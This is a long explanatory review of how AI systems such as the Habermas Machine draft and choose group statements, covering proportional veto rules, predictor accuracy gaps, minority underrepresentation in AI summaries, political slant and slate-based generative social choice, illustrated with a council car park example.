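Statements that survive at tolerance ε always make up at least a share ε of what the model writes, so at a tolerance of 0.1, 30 drafts will include a surviving statement at least 95% of the time. Identifying that statement takes far more drafts, because the number needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

Chooi and colleagues prove this with a model that can write only two texts, in a population where half the people prefer each. Each half can block the other's text if the model writes its own preferred text more than half the time. Ignoring the tolerance, the right answer is the text the model writes more often. A single draft is right at least half the time, but if the split is 51 to 49, it takes thousands of drafts to tell which text is more common.

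By the same reasoning, a batch of 16 drafts from the Habermas Machine will include, with 95% certainty, a statement that survives at a tolerance of about 0.19. At that tolerance, D and E, who make up 40% of the group, have the blocking power of 21%. The batch may well contain a better statement, but the theory doesn't guarantee one.

### The case against the Schulze method

Chooi and colleagues want a minority to have influence in every possible group. The Schulze method can't guarantee that, because it always gives a united majority its first choice.

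In an example with 99 neutral statements and one insulting one, majority rule lets a slight majority choose the insult. Under the proportional veto, the people it insults can block it even if they make up just over 1% of the population, because they prefer the other 99% of statements.

Tessler and colleagues, who built the Habermas Machine, measured in their 2024 study how far its group statements leaned towards each side. They split each group by whether people agreed or disagreed with a blunt position statement at the start. Groups were divided in 77% of the rounds, and the smaller side averaged 29% of the group.

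They then used a text encoder, a program that converts a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. This let them place every opinion and every group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree" for the question. They estimated the mix of majority and minority opinions that would put each statement where it fell. If the majority's opinions averaged 10 on this line and the minority's averaged 0, a statement at 7.1 would give the minority a weight of 0.29.

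That was the average weight in the first statements, exactly the minority's share. After the critiques it rose to 0.36, equivalent to a statement at 6.4. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority criticises it, and the revision moves towards the minority. This is good evidence that the machine didn't generally ignore minorities, despite its majoritarian voting rule.

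But an average of 0.29 could also come from giving the minority twice its share in half the groups and nothing in the rest. If D and E were in a group where the minority got nothing, the average would not help them. Chooi and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and it applies no matter how large the experiment is.

The measure is also rough. People's positions on the line correlated at 0.64 with their own ratings, so they explained about 41% of the variation. A single line from yes to no can't show whether a statement mentions the ambulances that cross the car park, and it puts a wheelchair user who supports the flats in the majority. Tessler and colleagues (2026) call the measure imperfect because common ground often involves new ways of framing an issue, which a mixture of the original opinions doesn't capture.

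Opinion moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, even though the minority had influenced the text. After the discussions in the 2024 study, the original majority had grown in 29 to 32% of rounds and the original minority in 20 to 26%. Seeing more statements that leaned towards the majority didn't predict this shift, so repetition probably wasn't the cause. The majority may have had better arguments, or people may have wanted to end up on the larger side.

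Chooi and colleagues suggest first removing every text outside the core, then using an ordinary rule such as the Borda count to choose among the rest. This would keep the minority's guarantee while letting the majority mostly decide which remaining text won.

### Protecting a minority in a shortlist

The Habermas Machine asks people to rank several statements, so a minority may also care about which statements reach the shortlist. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) extends the veto core from a single winner to a complete ranking. A complete ranking includes every option, so a coalition's objection limits how high an option can be placed rather than excluding it.

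They show that checking options one at a time isn't enough. In their example, five people rank options a, b, c and d. Three put b and d at the top, and the other two put both at the bottom. The collective ranking b, d, a, c passes the test for each option separately, because the two people in the minority disagree about which of b and d is worse, so neither option is last for both of them. Yet the two options that 40% of the group opposes take the top two places.

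Their stricter test considers sets of options together and rejects this ranking. The ranking passes if option a moves up to second place. Micha and Kizilkaya prove that some ranking always passes, and that a computer can find one without the running time growing exponentially with the size of the problem. If a council showed its residents only the top two drafts, this test would prevent both from being versions of X. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the veto to choosing several options together, as a council would if it published a slate of statements.

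### Results with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested methods for choosing a statement on six political topics, with ten runs per topic. Every run used 100 invented American adults, whose profiles gave details such as job, religion and political views. A language model, gpt-5-mini, wrote one statement from each person's point of view and then ranked all 100 statements on each person's behalf. Four times per run, the researchers gave the selection methods only 20 people and 20 statements, but they scored the choices against the full 100.

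The table gives the average critical ε for two of the topics, and for abortion again with conservative voters only. A lower ε is better. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the text with the fewest first choices, and plurality picks the text with the most first choices.

| Method | Abortion | Trust in institutions | Abortion, conservatives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0014 | 0.0013 |
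| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0025 | – |
| Schulze method | 0.0108 | 0.0033 | – |
| Instant-runoff voting | 0.0203 | 0.0050 | – |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0128 | – |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0072 | 0.1751 |
| Model given the topic only | 0.0103 | 0.0200 | 0.2775 |
| Model given the 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.0238 | 0.2313 |
| Model given statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0095 | 0.1980 |
| Model given the 20 people's profiles | 0.0030 | 0.0105 | 0.1065 |

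Veto by consumption scored close to zero on every topic, so 20 people and 20 drafts were enough in these cases. The method had an advantage on this measure because it was designed to find the veto core. Plurality did worse than picking at random on all six topics, perhaps because, with so many texts, one that most people dislike can win with the votes of a few enthusiasts.

The Schulze method's scores were low, though often about ten times as high as those of veto by consumption. Its worst average was on abortion, at about 0.01, which corresponds to one person in a hundred. On the other five topics, the average was 0.004 or less. The method can override a large minority, as it does with D and E, but on average it did not come close to doing so with these voters.

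The paper also says that the prompted models did better than the Schulze method. Its averages support this for abortion, but Schulze beat all four prompts on four other topics, and the results on policing were mixed.

The prompted models did much worse when all the voters were conservative. On abortion, the model given only the topic wrote statements that scored worse than a random choice. Chooi and colleagues had expected this, since developers train such models to suit the general population. Giving the model people's profiles helped, but it still scored far worse than veto by consumption. The problem was less severe on other topics, and on healthcare all four prompts beat a random choice. Still, a neighbourhood is rarely a cross-section of the country, so a council that asked a chatbot for a fair middle ground could get one that suits the country better than the neighbourhood.

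No real person wrote or ranked any of these statements. It was also difficult to make the model imitate 100 different people. When it scored the texts, some of the resulting rankings were almost the exact reverse of the order in which the texts appeared in the prompt. Asking repeatedly for the top ten and bottom ten produced more varied rankings, but real people might not give those rankings. The order of the voting rules, from Borda as the best of the standard ones to plurality as the worst, was the same in a collection of real election data, though those voters weren't choosing between group statements.

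### Who decides what the model is likely to write

A coalition's power depends on how often the model writes the texts that its members prefer. D and E can block X only if the other three texts make up more than 60% of the drafts. If the model writes X more than 40% of the time, D and E lose that power, and A, B and C gain the power to block Y. X is then the only text in the core, although nobody has changed their mind. A developer could accidentally cause this by prompting the model to focus on the main view.

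The 99 neutral texts have the same weakness. Chooi and colleagues treat the insult's rarity as a sign that it is a fringe position, but how often a model writes something doesn't show how many people in the group believe it. A sentence about wheelchair access might also appear in only one draft in a hundred, and people who dislike it could block it just as easily as the insult.

Chooi and colleagues accept that someone has to choose a distribution that is broadly acceptable to the voters. They point out that ordinary voting rules also involve a choice, because treating all options alike gives them equal weight. Equal weight can be absurd when there are infinitely many options. Suppose 100 people must choose a number between 0 and 1, and 99 of them like only 0 while one likes only 1. Those two numbers are a vanishingly small part of the range, so with equal weights, coalitions could veto the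 only two options anybody wants.

The paper suggests getting the drafts from a base model, which has learned to continue text but hasn't had the further training that turns it into an assistant. Such a model, the paper suggests, may be more politically moderate. A developer could also fine-tune a model for neutrality. In the paper's simulations, the model instead wrote from the perspective of a randomly chosen member of the group.

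Drawing the drafts from the group itself can remove the protection that the veto was meant to provide, even though it sounds the most democratic option. Suppose the model writes each resident's favourite text. A, B and C produce X, D produces Y and E produces Z, so X makes up 60% of the drafts and A, B and C can block everything else. The same happens with any majority whose members prefer all of their own texts to everyone else's. They are more than half of the people and supply more than half of the drafts, and the two shares add up to more than the 100% needed to block. A minority facing a united majority then has no more protection than under majority rule. Real opinions overlap more than this, which may be why the problem didn't appear in the simulations.

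Chooi and colleagues also consider weighting each text by how much people value it in total. They prove that if more than half the group ranks a text first, by a margin of at least ε, and that text has more than half of the total value, it is the only one in the core. They consider this natural, since a popular text should be harder to block. D and E might disagree. The method also requires comparing how strongly different people feel, which using rankings was supposed to avoid.

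Other work on the veto core makes this choice an explicit setting. In *k-Approval Veto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025), each person approves their k favourite options, and each option's weight is its share of the approvals. For the car park, only X survives when k is 1, and only Y survives when k is 2, 3 or 4. According to *Regularizing the Veto Core*, the choice of k controls the trade-off between majority power and minority protection. Someone still has to judge which k to use, but residents could argue about that before the drafting starts, which is harder to do with a language model's tendencies.

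A council that relies on a model's own distribution can at least test how much the result depends on it. The council could fix the drafting prompt before anyone reads the opinions, publish the prompt, and run the procedure again with a different model. If both models produce Y, D and E have some reason to trust the result. If the second model produces X, the choice of model has decided whether two people in five can block a text that they both rank last and that would be issued in their name.

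## How the system itself can favour some participants

Suppose the council has invited the right people and chosen a rule that counts each of them once. One of the thirty contributors is a carer who drives his mother to the surgery beside the car park. He types on his phone between shifts: "Not sure about the flats. Mum can't manage the walk from the main road, so if the disabled bays go she'll stop seeing the doctor." The rule gives his ranking of the drafts the same weight as anyone else's, but he doesn't write that ranking. One model writes the drafts, and another infers his ranking from those two sentences. He can lose influence before, during or after either step.

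### Putting a view into words

Some people find it much easier than others to write down what they think. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, point out that public hearings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and exclude many shift workers and non-native speakers. The carer can write from home instead of travelling to a meeting, but he opens with a doubt and makes his point through a story. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), deliberative forums often prefer formal reasoning to stories, and a language model could help by turning a story into a structured argument.

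However, a model can change an opinion while rewriting it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) measures this for models that turn people's texts into social media posts. If x is the opinion in the original and y the opinion in the post, the bias is

β = y − x.

In one test, the researchers added a line to the model's instructions and varied it from strong support for conservative views to strong support for liberal ones. The bias became more liberal as the line did, most visibly in posts about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. If the council offered a rewriting assistant, the residents who find writing hardest would probably use it most, so any bias would mainly affect their contributions. The assistant would be safer if it asked the carer questions, let him approve the wording, and kept his original text alongside it.

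The council could also accept spoken contributions. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) studies VoicesView, a tool that transcribes and summarises comments from council meetings. It warns that speech recognition makes substantially more errors for Black speakers than for White speakers, and can insert words that nobody said. VoicesView's summaries cite the recording of each comment, so anyone who suspects a mistake can check.

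### Which drafts exist to be chosen

Political scientists use the term "agenda control" for the power to decide what goes to a vote. In these systems, the drafting model has much of this power. Among the four drafts that residents A to E scored, the Schulze method picks X, the majority's text. If the model never writes X, the winner is Y, which accepts building only if the council replaces every parking space. If it writes neither X nor Y, the winner is W, the draft for the smaller block. The residents' preferences and the voting rule are the same in all three cases.

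The system can favour some participants without anyone intending it. Suppose the model mentions disabled bays in one draft out of a hundred. The chance that at least one of 16 drafts mentions them is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. With 32 drafts it is about 27%, and the council would need about 300 drafts to reach 95%. Tessler and colleagues say the drafts should ideally reflect the spread of opinion in the group, with different drafts using different framings and favouring different people's views. They suggest using their text encoder to measure how well a set of drafts does this.

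In research on US rule-making, models that weren't given people's opinions tended to leave out some groups' views. Federal agencies invite public comments on proposed rules, and *DOCKET* (2026) asked models how such rules should change, then compared their answers with real comments. The answers read like public comments, but they mostly contained the claims that government and industry commenters made most often. They rarely included what unions, advocates or individuals had said, even when the model was asked to write as a particular kind of person. A model that drafts group statements probably omits less, because it has the residents' opinions to work from. But asking it for several points of view may not be enough to get a council varied drafts.

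### Whose preferences the predictor misses

Even if a draft protects the disabled bays, the agreement predictor still has to predict that the carer would prefer it. Tessler and colleagues argue that a fair predictor should be equally accurate for everyone, and accurate enough to be useful to each person.

General-purpose reward models, which score chatbot answers, don't meet the first condition. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested how well these models predict which of two texts people prefer when the texts are in African American Language and when they are in White Mainstream English. Every model did worse on the African American Language versions, by 4 percentage points on average. One likely reason is that their training data contain few texts in that dialect.

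Suppose a group is choosing between two drafts, and the predictor guesses a person's preference correctly with probability p. The person's simulated vote goes to the draft they prefer with probability p and to the other draft otherwise, so on average it is worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

of a vote. With an accuracy of 80%, that is 0.60 of a vote, and with 76% it is 0.52. A drop of 4 percentage points therefore costs the person about 13% of their influence. At 50% they have no influence, although the system still counts a vote in their name. The starting figure of 80% is invented, and nobody built the reward models in that study for group statements, so the loss in a system like the Habermas Machine could be larger or smaller.

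### Fitting a thousand opinions into one text

A statement for a thousand people can't include something from each of them, as a statement for five can. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025, revised March 2026), Zhu and colleagues measured whose opinions get left out. They recruited 300 Americans for each of ten questions. Five were policy questions with two sides, and five were open questions, such as how to improve tipping. Five language models wrote 750 summaries from the resulting 3,000 opinions.

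Another 4,500 people then each wrote an opinion and judged a summary. They rated from 1 to 5 how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and how much they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. The opinions and judgements make up the DeliberationBank dataset. Although the texts are summaries, how well a text reflects people's perspectives matters just as much for a group statement.

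Asking people to judge every summary would be slow, so Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human judgements. Given a person's opinion and a summary, it predicts that person's ratings of the summary on a scale from 0 to 1. They used it to compare 18 language models. GPT-5-mini had the highest overall score, 0.622, and the smallest model tested had the lowest, 0.550.

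To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would be good or bad for the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. They asked everyone whether their opinion differed from most Americans' and treated those who said yes as a minority. The table shows how much lower the minority's scores for representation were than everyone else's.

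| Who counts as the minority | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| People who say their opinion differs from most | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| People whose text is unusual (average gap) | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| A random group of the same size as the row above | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

All 18 models represented the self-described minority less well than other participants on both questions. A gap of 0.08 on the judge's scale equals 0.64 of a point on the original five-point scale. That gap is slightly larger than the difference in overall score between the best and worst models, so choosing a better model might not help a minority much. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the gap was wider on tariffs because fewer people saw themselves as a minority on that question, which made them easier to overlook.

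The second row uses a different definition of minority. The researchers used a text encoder to find opinions that were unlike others with the same stance or on the same topic. One person wrote that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, and another used AI to help ferment kombucha. Neither thought they were in a minority. A third person did think so, but had written only that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and more data were needed, as many others had.

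The two definitions pick out mostly different people, since fewer than 10% of those who met at least one definition met both. The paper gives an "intersection rate" of 0.018 for tariffs. If that is a share of all 1,000 people, 18 met both definitions, compared with about 12 expected if the two groups were unrelated. Feeling out of step with the country therefore has little to do with writing something unusual.

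The gap for unusual texts comes partly from the method, because a summary that covers the most common points will naturally resemble an unusual opinion less. The random groups show that the gap isn't due to chance, but they don't rule out this explanation. A small gap can also be fair, since a summary of 1,000 opinions can reasonably give less space to a point that only three people made. The result for people who felt they were in a minority is more worrying, because many of them had said nothing unusual. Zhu and colleagues think that hesitant or unclear writing makes such opinions easier to overlook. The carer, who is unsure about the flats and may be the only one to mention the bays, could be underrepresented for both reasons.

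Nobody in either minority rated these summaries, so all the scores in the table come from DeliberationJudge. Its representation scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.47), though better than those of the general-purpose models. If it misreads hesitant or unusual writing, some of the measured gap is due to that error.

On two new topics, the correlation fell to 0.20. For a version of GPT-4.1 with the same training, it fell from 0.29 to 0.16, so using a larger model didn't solve the problem. An agreement predictor does much the same job as DeliberationJudge, and it probably wasn't trained on a topic like a council's car park.

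### Order, and summarising in stages

An opinion's position in the list could also affect its influence, but Zhu and colleagues' analysis found no meaningful effect. When two of the models summarised lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions, how well they represented an opinion didn't depend consistently on its position. The paper's introduction nevertheless includes order bias among its findings, and Enríquez and colleagues cite the paper for it.

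*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) found that order did matter when five language models summarised debates in the European Parliament. The study checked how much of each speaker's contribution a reader could recover from the summary. The models tended to leave out speeches from the middle of a debate, and they represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully. Perhaps order matters more for speeches than for short survey answers. A builder can easily guard against order effects by shuffling the opinions before each draft, as the 2022 system does.

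Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention didn't help. Cunningham and colleagues had more success with summarising in stages. A model first reduced each speech to its issues, positions, arguments and proposals, then combined the results. This reduced the effect of speaking order for all five models, but differences between parties and languages remained.

Working in stages can also remove a minority's view altogether. This could happen under the plan to seat 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten and combine the tables in clusters of ten. Suppose a table's statement includes a point only if at least three of its ten members raise it, and each later stage also requires three out of ten. With random seating, a point that 20% of residents raise will almost always reach the final statement, but a point that 10% (100 people) raise will reach it only about once in 400 attempts.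 Yet 27 people could get a point into the final statement if they sat in threes at three tables in each of three clusters. Real statements wouldn't follow such a strict rule, but whoever assigns the seats could still affect which minorities are mentioned.

### Revision, and speaking through the machine

Critiques helped minorities on average in the Habermas Machine, but the carer benefits only if he notices that the bays are missing and has the time and confidence to say so. Someone building such a system might therefore want the AI to raise the carer's point for him.

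Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested a version of this in South Korea. They put 96 people into 24 online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups discussed whom an imaginary company should promote and which contractor it should hire. The instructions steered seniors towards the safe option and juniors towards the bold one. Seniors could award a bonus, and juniors believed their pay depended on what the seniors thought of them.

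Every group had one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments to the majority's view. In the other half, juniors could also send the AI private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own opinions. The seniors didn't know about these messages. The table gives the juniors' averages, with ratings from 1 to 7.

| | No AI | AI argues | AI argues and relays |
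|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Juniors felt less safe, more marginalised and less satisfied when the AI relayed their views. Lee and colleagues also report that relaying increased participation, but the evidence for this is weaker. Juniors typed more but didn't send more messages, and the increase in typing was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

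Interviews suggest why the relay backfired. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. The junior then had to watch the group dismiss their argument and could not defend it as their own. Some juniors disliked the AI's wording or found it hard to time their messages, because the AI posted only after every eighth turn. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026), by two of the researchers, concludes that hiding who made a contribution can protect that person but also take away their sense that it is theirs.

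Juniors were happier when the AI only made its own arguments, perhaps because they were no longer alone in disagreeing. But they didn't gain much power. Across all conditions, about 80% of decisions matched what the seniors wanted.

Only 12 juniors used the relay, and they were playing roles in 20-minute discussions. The Habermas Machine is also different, because everyone's opinion goes through the model and everyone knows it. The relay experiment is more relevant to a council that wants to add an AI to an ordinary meeting to speak for quieter residents. The others in such a meeting should at least know that some of the AI's points come from a resident.

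### Whether the model's politics enter the text

Many studies have found that language models give left-leaning answers to political questions, although *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) criticises much of this research for relying on multiple-choice questionnaires. Stray (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, instead had 7,434 people rate models' written answers on controversial issues. By default, GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok did not. But a model that drafts a group statement works from other people's opinions, so its own leanings may have less effect or may appear only in what the statement leaves out.

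Studies of summaries are more relevant, though their findings differ. Cunningham and colleagues found that left-of-centre parties fared better in summaries of European Parliament debates, mainly because the models left out less of what those parties said. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of news articles from the left, centre and right. The direction of the slant depended on the model family, and every model underrepresented the centre, which made up 4% to 22% of the content instead of a third. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked for neutral summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets, then compared them with left-wing and right-wing coverage of the same events. GPT's summaries leaned slightly left and Gemini's leaned right.

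The slant of a model's answers doesn't reliably predict the slant of its summaries. Gemini's answers leaned liberal in Stray's study, but its summaries leaned right in this one. Llama's answers also leaned liberal, while the Llama 3 summaries in *When Bigger Isn't Better* leaned moderately right. These comparisons are rough because the studies measured slant differently and may have used different versions of the models.

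Summaries can also be less slanted than the texts they are based on. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that AI summaries reduced the ideological slant of 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, and nearly always kept neutral articles neutral. But Microsoft's Edge browser reduced the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles and a far smaller share of left-leaning ones. A less slanted summary may be an improvement for a news reader, but a group statement that toned down one side's opinions more than the other's would be unfair to that side.

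None of these studies tested statements written for a group whose members could say how well the text represented them. The AI system's developer could do this with pairs of groups, one with three people for the flats and two against, and the other with the numbers reversed. The opinions in each pair should be equally long and equally strong. If people who share the minority's view consistently rate the statement higher when the minority supports the flats, the system favours that side. Until someone runs such a test, a council has no good reason to assume either that its model is neutral or that it leans left.

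### What the remedies can repair

Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people how the predictor has ranked the drafts on their behalf and letting them correct it. This would help the carer, since he knows which draft he prefers. Few people will check 16 drafts, so the system could show only the winner and its closest rivals. It shouldn't treat silence as approval, since few Habermolt users revised what their agents had written. Corrections would also let someone submit a false ranking to defeat a draft they dislike, but that is possible whenever people cast their own votes. In the Habermas Machine, prediction errors do the most harm when the system discards drafts, before people rank the finalists.

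The system could also ask a clarifying question when it is unsure what someone wants. Asking the carer "Would you accept the flats if the disabled bays stayed?" would resolve most of the doubt about their view. But a predictor can be confidently wrong about what someone wants if it rarely saw their dialect in training, so it would be better to ask everyone at least one question. Tessler and colleagues also suggest considering a range of possible preferences for each person instead of a single best guess. This avoids some confident mistakes, but if every ranking seems equally likely, the person will appear indifferent and have little influence on the result unless the system asks them what they want.

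Audits can show whether the predictor is less accurate for some groups, but an auditor would need about 1,700 independent comparisons from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 76%. A developer could collect that many, but a council with thirty contributors couldn't. DeliberationBank suggests that checking by race, age or dialect isn't enough. Auditors should also check accuracy for people who feel they are in a minority and, separately, for people who write something unusual, because the two groups mostly don't overlap. They should also have both groups rate the final text, because even an accurate predictor can't restore a point that every draft left out.

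More varied drafts would address that problem. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) proposes combining people's beliefs before a model writes anything, because systems that summarise opinions can suppress minority views. A simpler safeguard is to require each contributor's main point to appear in at least one draft, or to let contributors submit their own drafts, which would take some agenda control away from the model. But adding drafts gives the predictor more chances to overrate one, and under a proportional veto it would also change which coalitions can block which drafts.

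With only thirty contributors, the council can also check the statement by hand before publishing it. It can send each person the sentence meant to reflect their main point and ask whether it does. If the council can't find a sentence to send the carer, the statement has left him out.

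## Several statements, recorded dissent and lotteries

The methods so far all produce one text for the council to publish. Twenty of the thirty contributors oppose the flats and ten support them, so a text that takes a clear position will contradict some of them. The council could instead publish several statements, print the minority's objection beside the majority's text, or draw one statement by lot.

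### Two statements for ten people

A slate is a small set of statements that together represent a group. The consultation platform Polis picks its representative statements from those participants posted. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write new ones. It proves that the slate will represent every large enough subgroup with shared views, provided the model answers two kinds of query correctly.

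A discriminative query is a request to predict how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement, and the agreement predictor answers it. A generative query is a request for a new statement that suits part of a group. It specifies the group and a number r, and the right answer is the statement whose r-th highest rating in that group is as high as possible. If r is the size of the group, the answer is the statement that is best for the least satisfied person, and if r is 1, it is one person's ideal statement.

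With n people and k statements, each statement should represent n/k people. The procedure has three steps:

1. Ask for the statement that n/k of the people would rate as highly as possible.
2. Add it to the slate and match it with the n/k people who would rate it highest.
3. Set those people aside and repeat with everyone else until the slate is full.

Suppose ten residents other than A to E score four drafts from 1 to 10. X, W and Z are the same as before, and V says the council should build all 40 flats.

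| | X (no building) | W (smaller block, parking replaced) | Z (bland) | V (all 40 flats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five firm opponents | 9 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| One doubtful opponent | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Four supporters | 1 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Round 1: fifth-highest of ten scores | 9 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Round 2: fifth-highest of the last five | 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

In a slate of two statements, each should represent five people. X wins the first round, and the procedure sets the five firm opponents aside. Only five people remain, so the fifth-highest score for each statement is also its lowest, and W wins the second round. Everyone now scores at least one of the two statements 6 or higher. If the council could publish only one statement, the mean and the Schulze method would both select X, which the supporters score 1, and the minimum would select Z.

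### How much the guarantee covers

Fish and colleagues call their guarantee balanced justified representation. It requires that people can be matched to statements, in equal numbers as far as rounding allows, so that no coalition is neglected. A coalition is neglected if it has at least n/k members, its members would all rate the same other statement at or above a certain level, and each is matched with a statement they rate below it.

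This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In the example, the five firm opponents can insist on X, because they all score it 9. The four supporters are one short of the five people needed to insist on a statement, so a slate of X and Z would satisfy the guarantee, and so would two versions of X. The procedure gave the supporters a better result than either of those slates, but the guarantee didn't require it.

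The supporters' position depends on how many statements the slate has. With three, a coalition needs only a third of the group, so four people in ten are enough, and at least one of them must be matched with V. Similarly, the ten contributors who want the flats cannot claim a statement on a slate of two, which requires fifteen people, but they can on a slate of three if they agree on one. A council that chooses the number of statements after reading the opinions is therefore also deciding whether the minority gets one.

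Equal matching also prevents a smaller group from getting more than its share of the statements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* explains that ordinary justified representation only requires that somebody in each large enough group with a shared preference approves of something on the slate. If two thirds of the people hold one view and a third hold another, a slate of three statements could meet this requirement while giving the smaller side two of them.

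Fish and colleagues also wanted to favour specific statements. Suppose a slate of two statements has to represent two people. Each person has a favourite that they score 3 and the other person scores 0, and both give a 2 to each of two vaguer statements. Some older standards add up each person's scores for the whole slate, so they rank the vaguer pair higher, because it is worth 4 to each person instead of 3. Balanced justified representation requires the two favourites.

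The proof assumes that a generative query can take in everyone's opinions, which may not fit into one prompt. If 1,000 people want a slate of five statements and the model can read the opinions of only 160 people at a time, no procedure can guarantee representation, however many queries it makes. Fish and colleagues show that random samples are enough if people's opinions have some structure, for example if they vary along a few dimensions such as religious to secular. The sample size needed doesn't grow with the population, but it grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of statements, so doubling the number of statements multiplies it by about 16.

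### What people thought of the slates

In November 2023, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to their users. They chose the sample to reflect the country in age, gender and race. Participants wrote free-text answers and rated some example statements, and the system produced a slate of five statements. A new sample of 100 people then rated the slate, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the total rating.

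Of these 100 people, 75 said that their statement captured their full opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". The equal matching gave nobody a statement that they rated below another on the slate.

Four of the five statements were about privacy and users' control over their data, and the fifth said that chatbots should not give false or misleading information. The repetition seems fair, since 72 of the first 100 people had mentioned privacy or control unprompted. But it makes the 93% harder to interpret, because a single statement about privacy might have satisfied many of the same people. Each group of 20 clearly preferred its own statement to the other four, but the researchers had used the same ratings to form the groups, so this preference was likely regardless of what the statements said.

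The other seven people felt "somewhat" represented at best. Four of them didn't trust companies to respect privacy choices or keep data safe, and three thought the benefits of using all the available data outweighed the risks to privacy. With a slate of five statements, the guarantee only covers views shared by at least about 20 people in 100, so it didn't cover either group.

A later version of the paper includes a study on abortion, which is a harder test because people disagree about it more sharply. Again, 100 US residents described their views and a different 100 rated the resulting slate. On a seven-point scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally", 84 of the second group gave their statement one of the top two ratings, both above "very well". Neither study tested whether people would accept the slate as the position of a group they belonged to, which is what a council would be asking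 of its residents.

Fish and colleagues also checked the discriminative query on the 100 people who had described their views on abortion. They gave GPT-4o each person's written answers, ratings of four statements and reasons for those ratings, and asked it to predict the person's rating of a fifth. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. The carer who typed two sentences on his phone would give it much less information.

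The model was worse at generative queries. It was poor at identifying which people could agree with one another, and an earlier version tended to write bland statements for large, mixed groups. It wrote well for people who already held similar views. The researchers therefore used other methods to find such people, had the model write statements for several of these smaller groups, and used predicted ratings to choose among the results.

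### Sharing out words instead of statements

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a sequel with the same main title as the original paper, replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on their total length. Each person controls an equal share of the words. If 80 people have 160 words between them, each person controls two, and a 30-word statement needs 15 supporters.

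The procedure first looks for statements that enough people would rate at the top of the scale, with longer statements needing more supporters. Whenever it finds one, it adds the statement and sets those supporters aside. When it can find no more, it accepts slightly lower ratings and tries again. The number of statements therefore depends on how opinion divides, which removes one decision that a council could manipulate.

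Boehmer and colleagues show why length matters with an example of ten people, nine of whom hold one opinion while the tenth holds the opposite. A slate with one short statement for each side represents everybody in a sense, but a reader would think the group was evenly split. Under the word budget, the majority's opinion gets nine tenths of the space.

They also work out how much the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. Suppose the predictor is never wrong by more than one level on the rating scale, and every statement the model writes has at least 80% of the support that the best one would have. Then the guarantee covers only coalitions that are at least 1.25 times the usual size and whose members are all more than two levels worse off than they could be, which is a lot on a six-level scale. The calculation depends on the predictor's largest error, whereas the 0.93 that Fish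 and colleagues measured is an average. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure relying on equally inaccurate answers about ratings can guarantee a shortfall smaller than two levels.

They tested the method, which they call PROSE, on three sets of 80 patients' drug reviews and on 41 people's suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The table gives the average score, from 1 to 6, for how well people's assigned statements suited them.

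| Method | Birth control, all ratings | Birth control, extreme and middle ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| One statement per cluster of similar texts | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| Five statements of any length | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| One prompt with everyone's text | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| One prompt with the topic only | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

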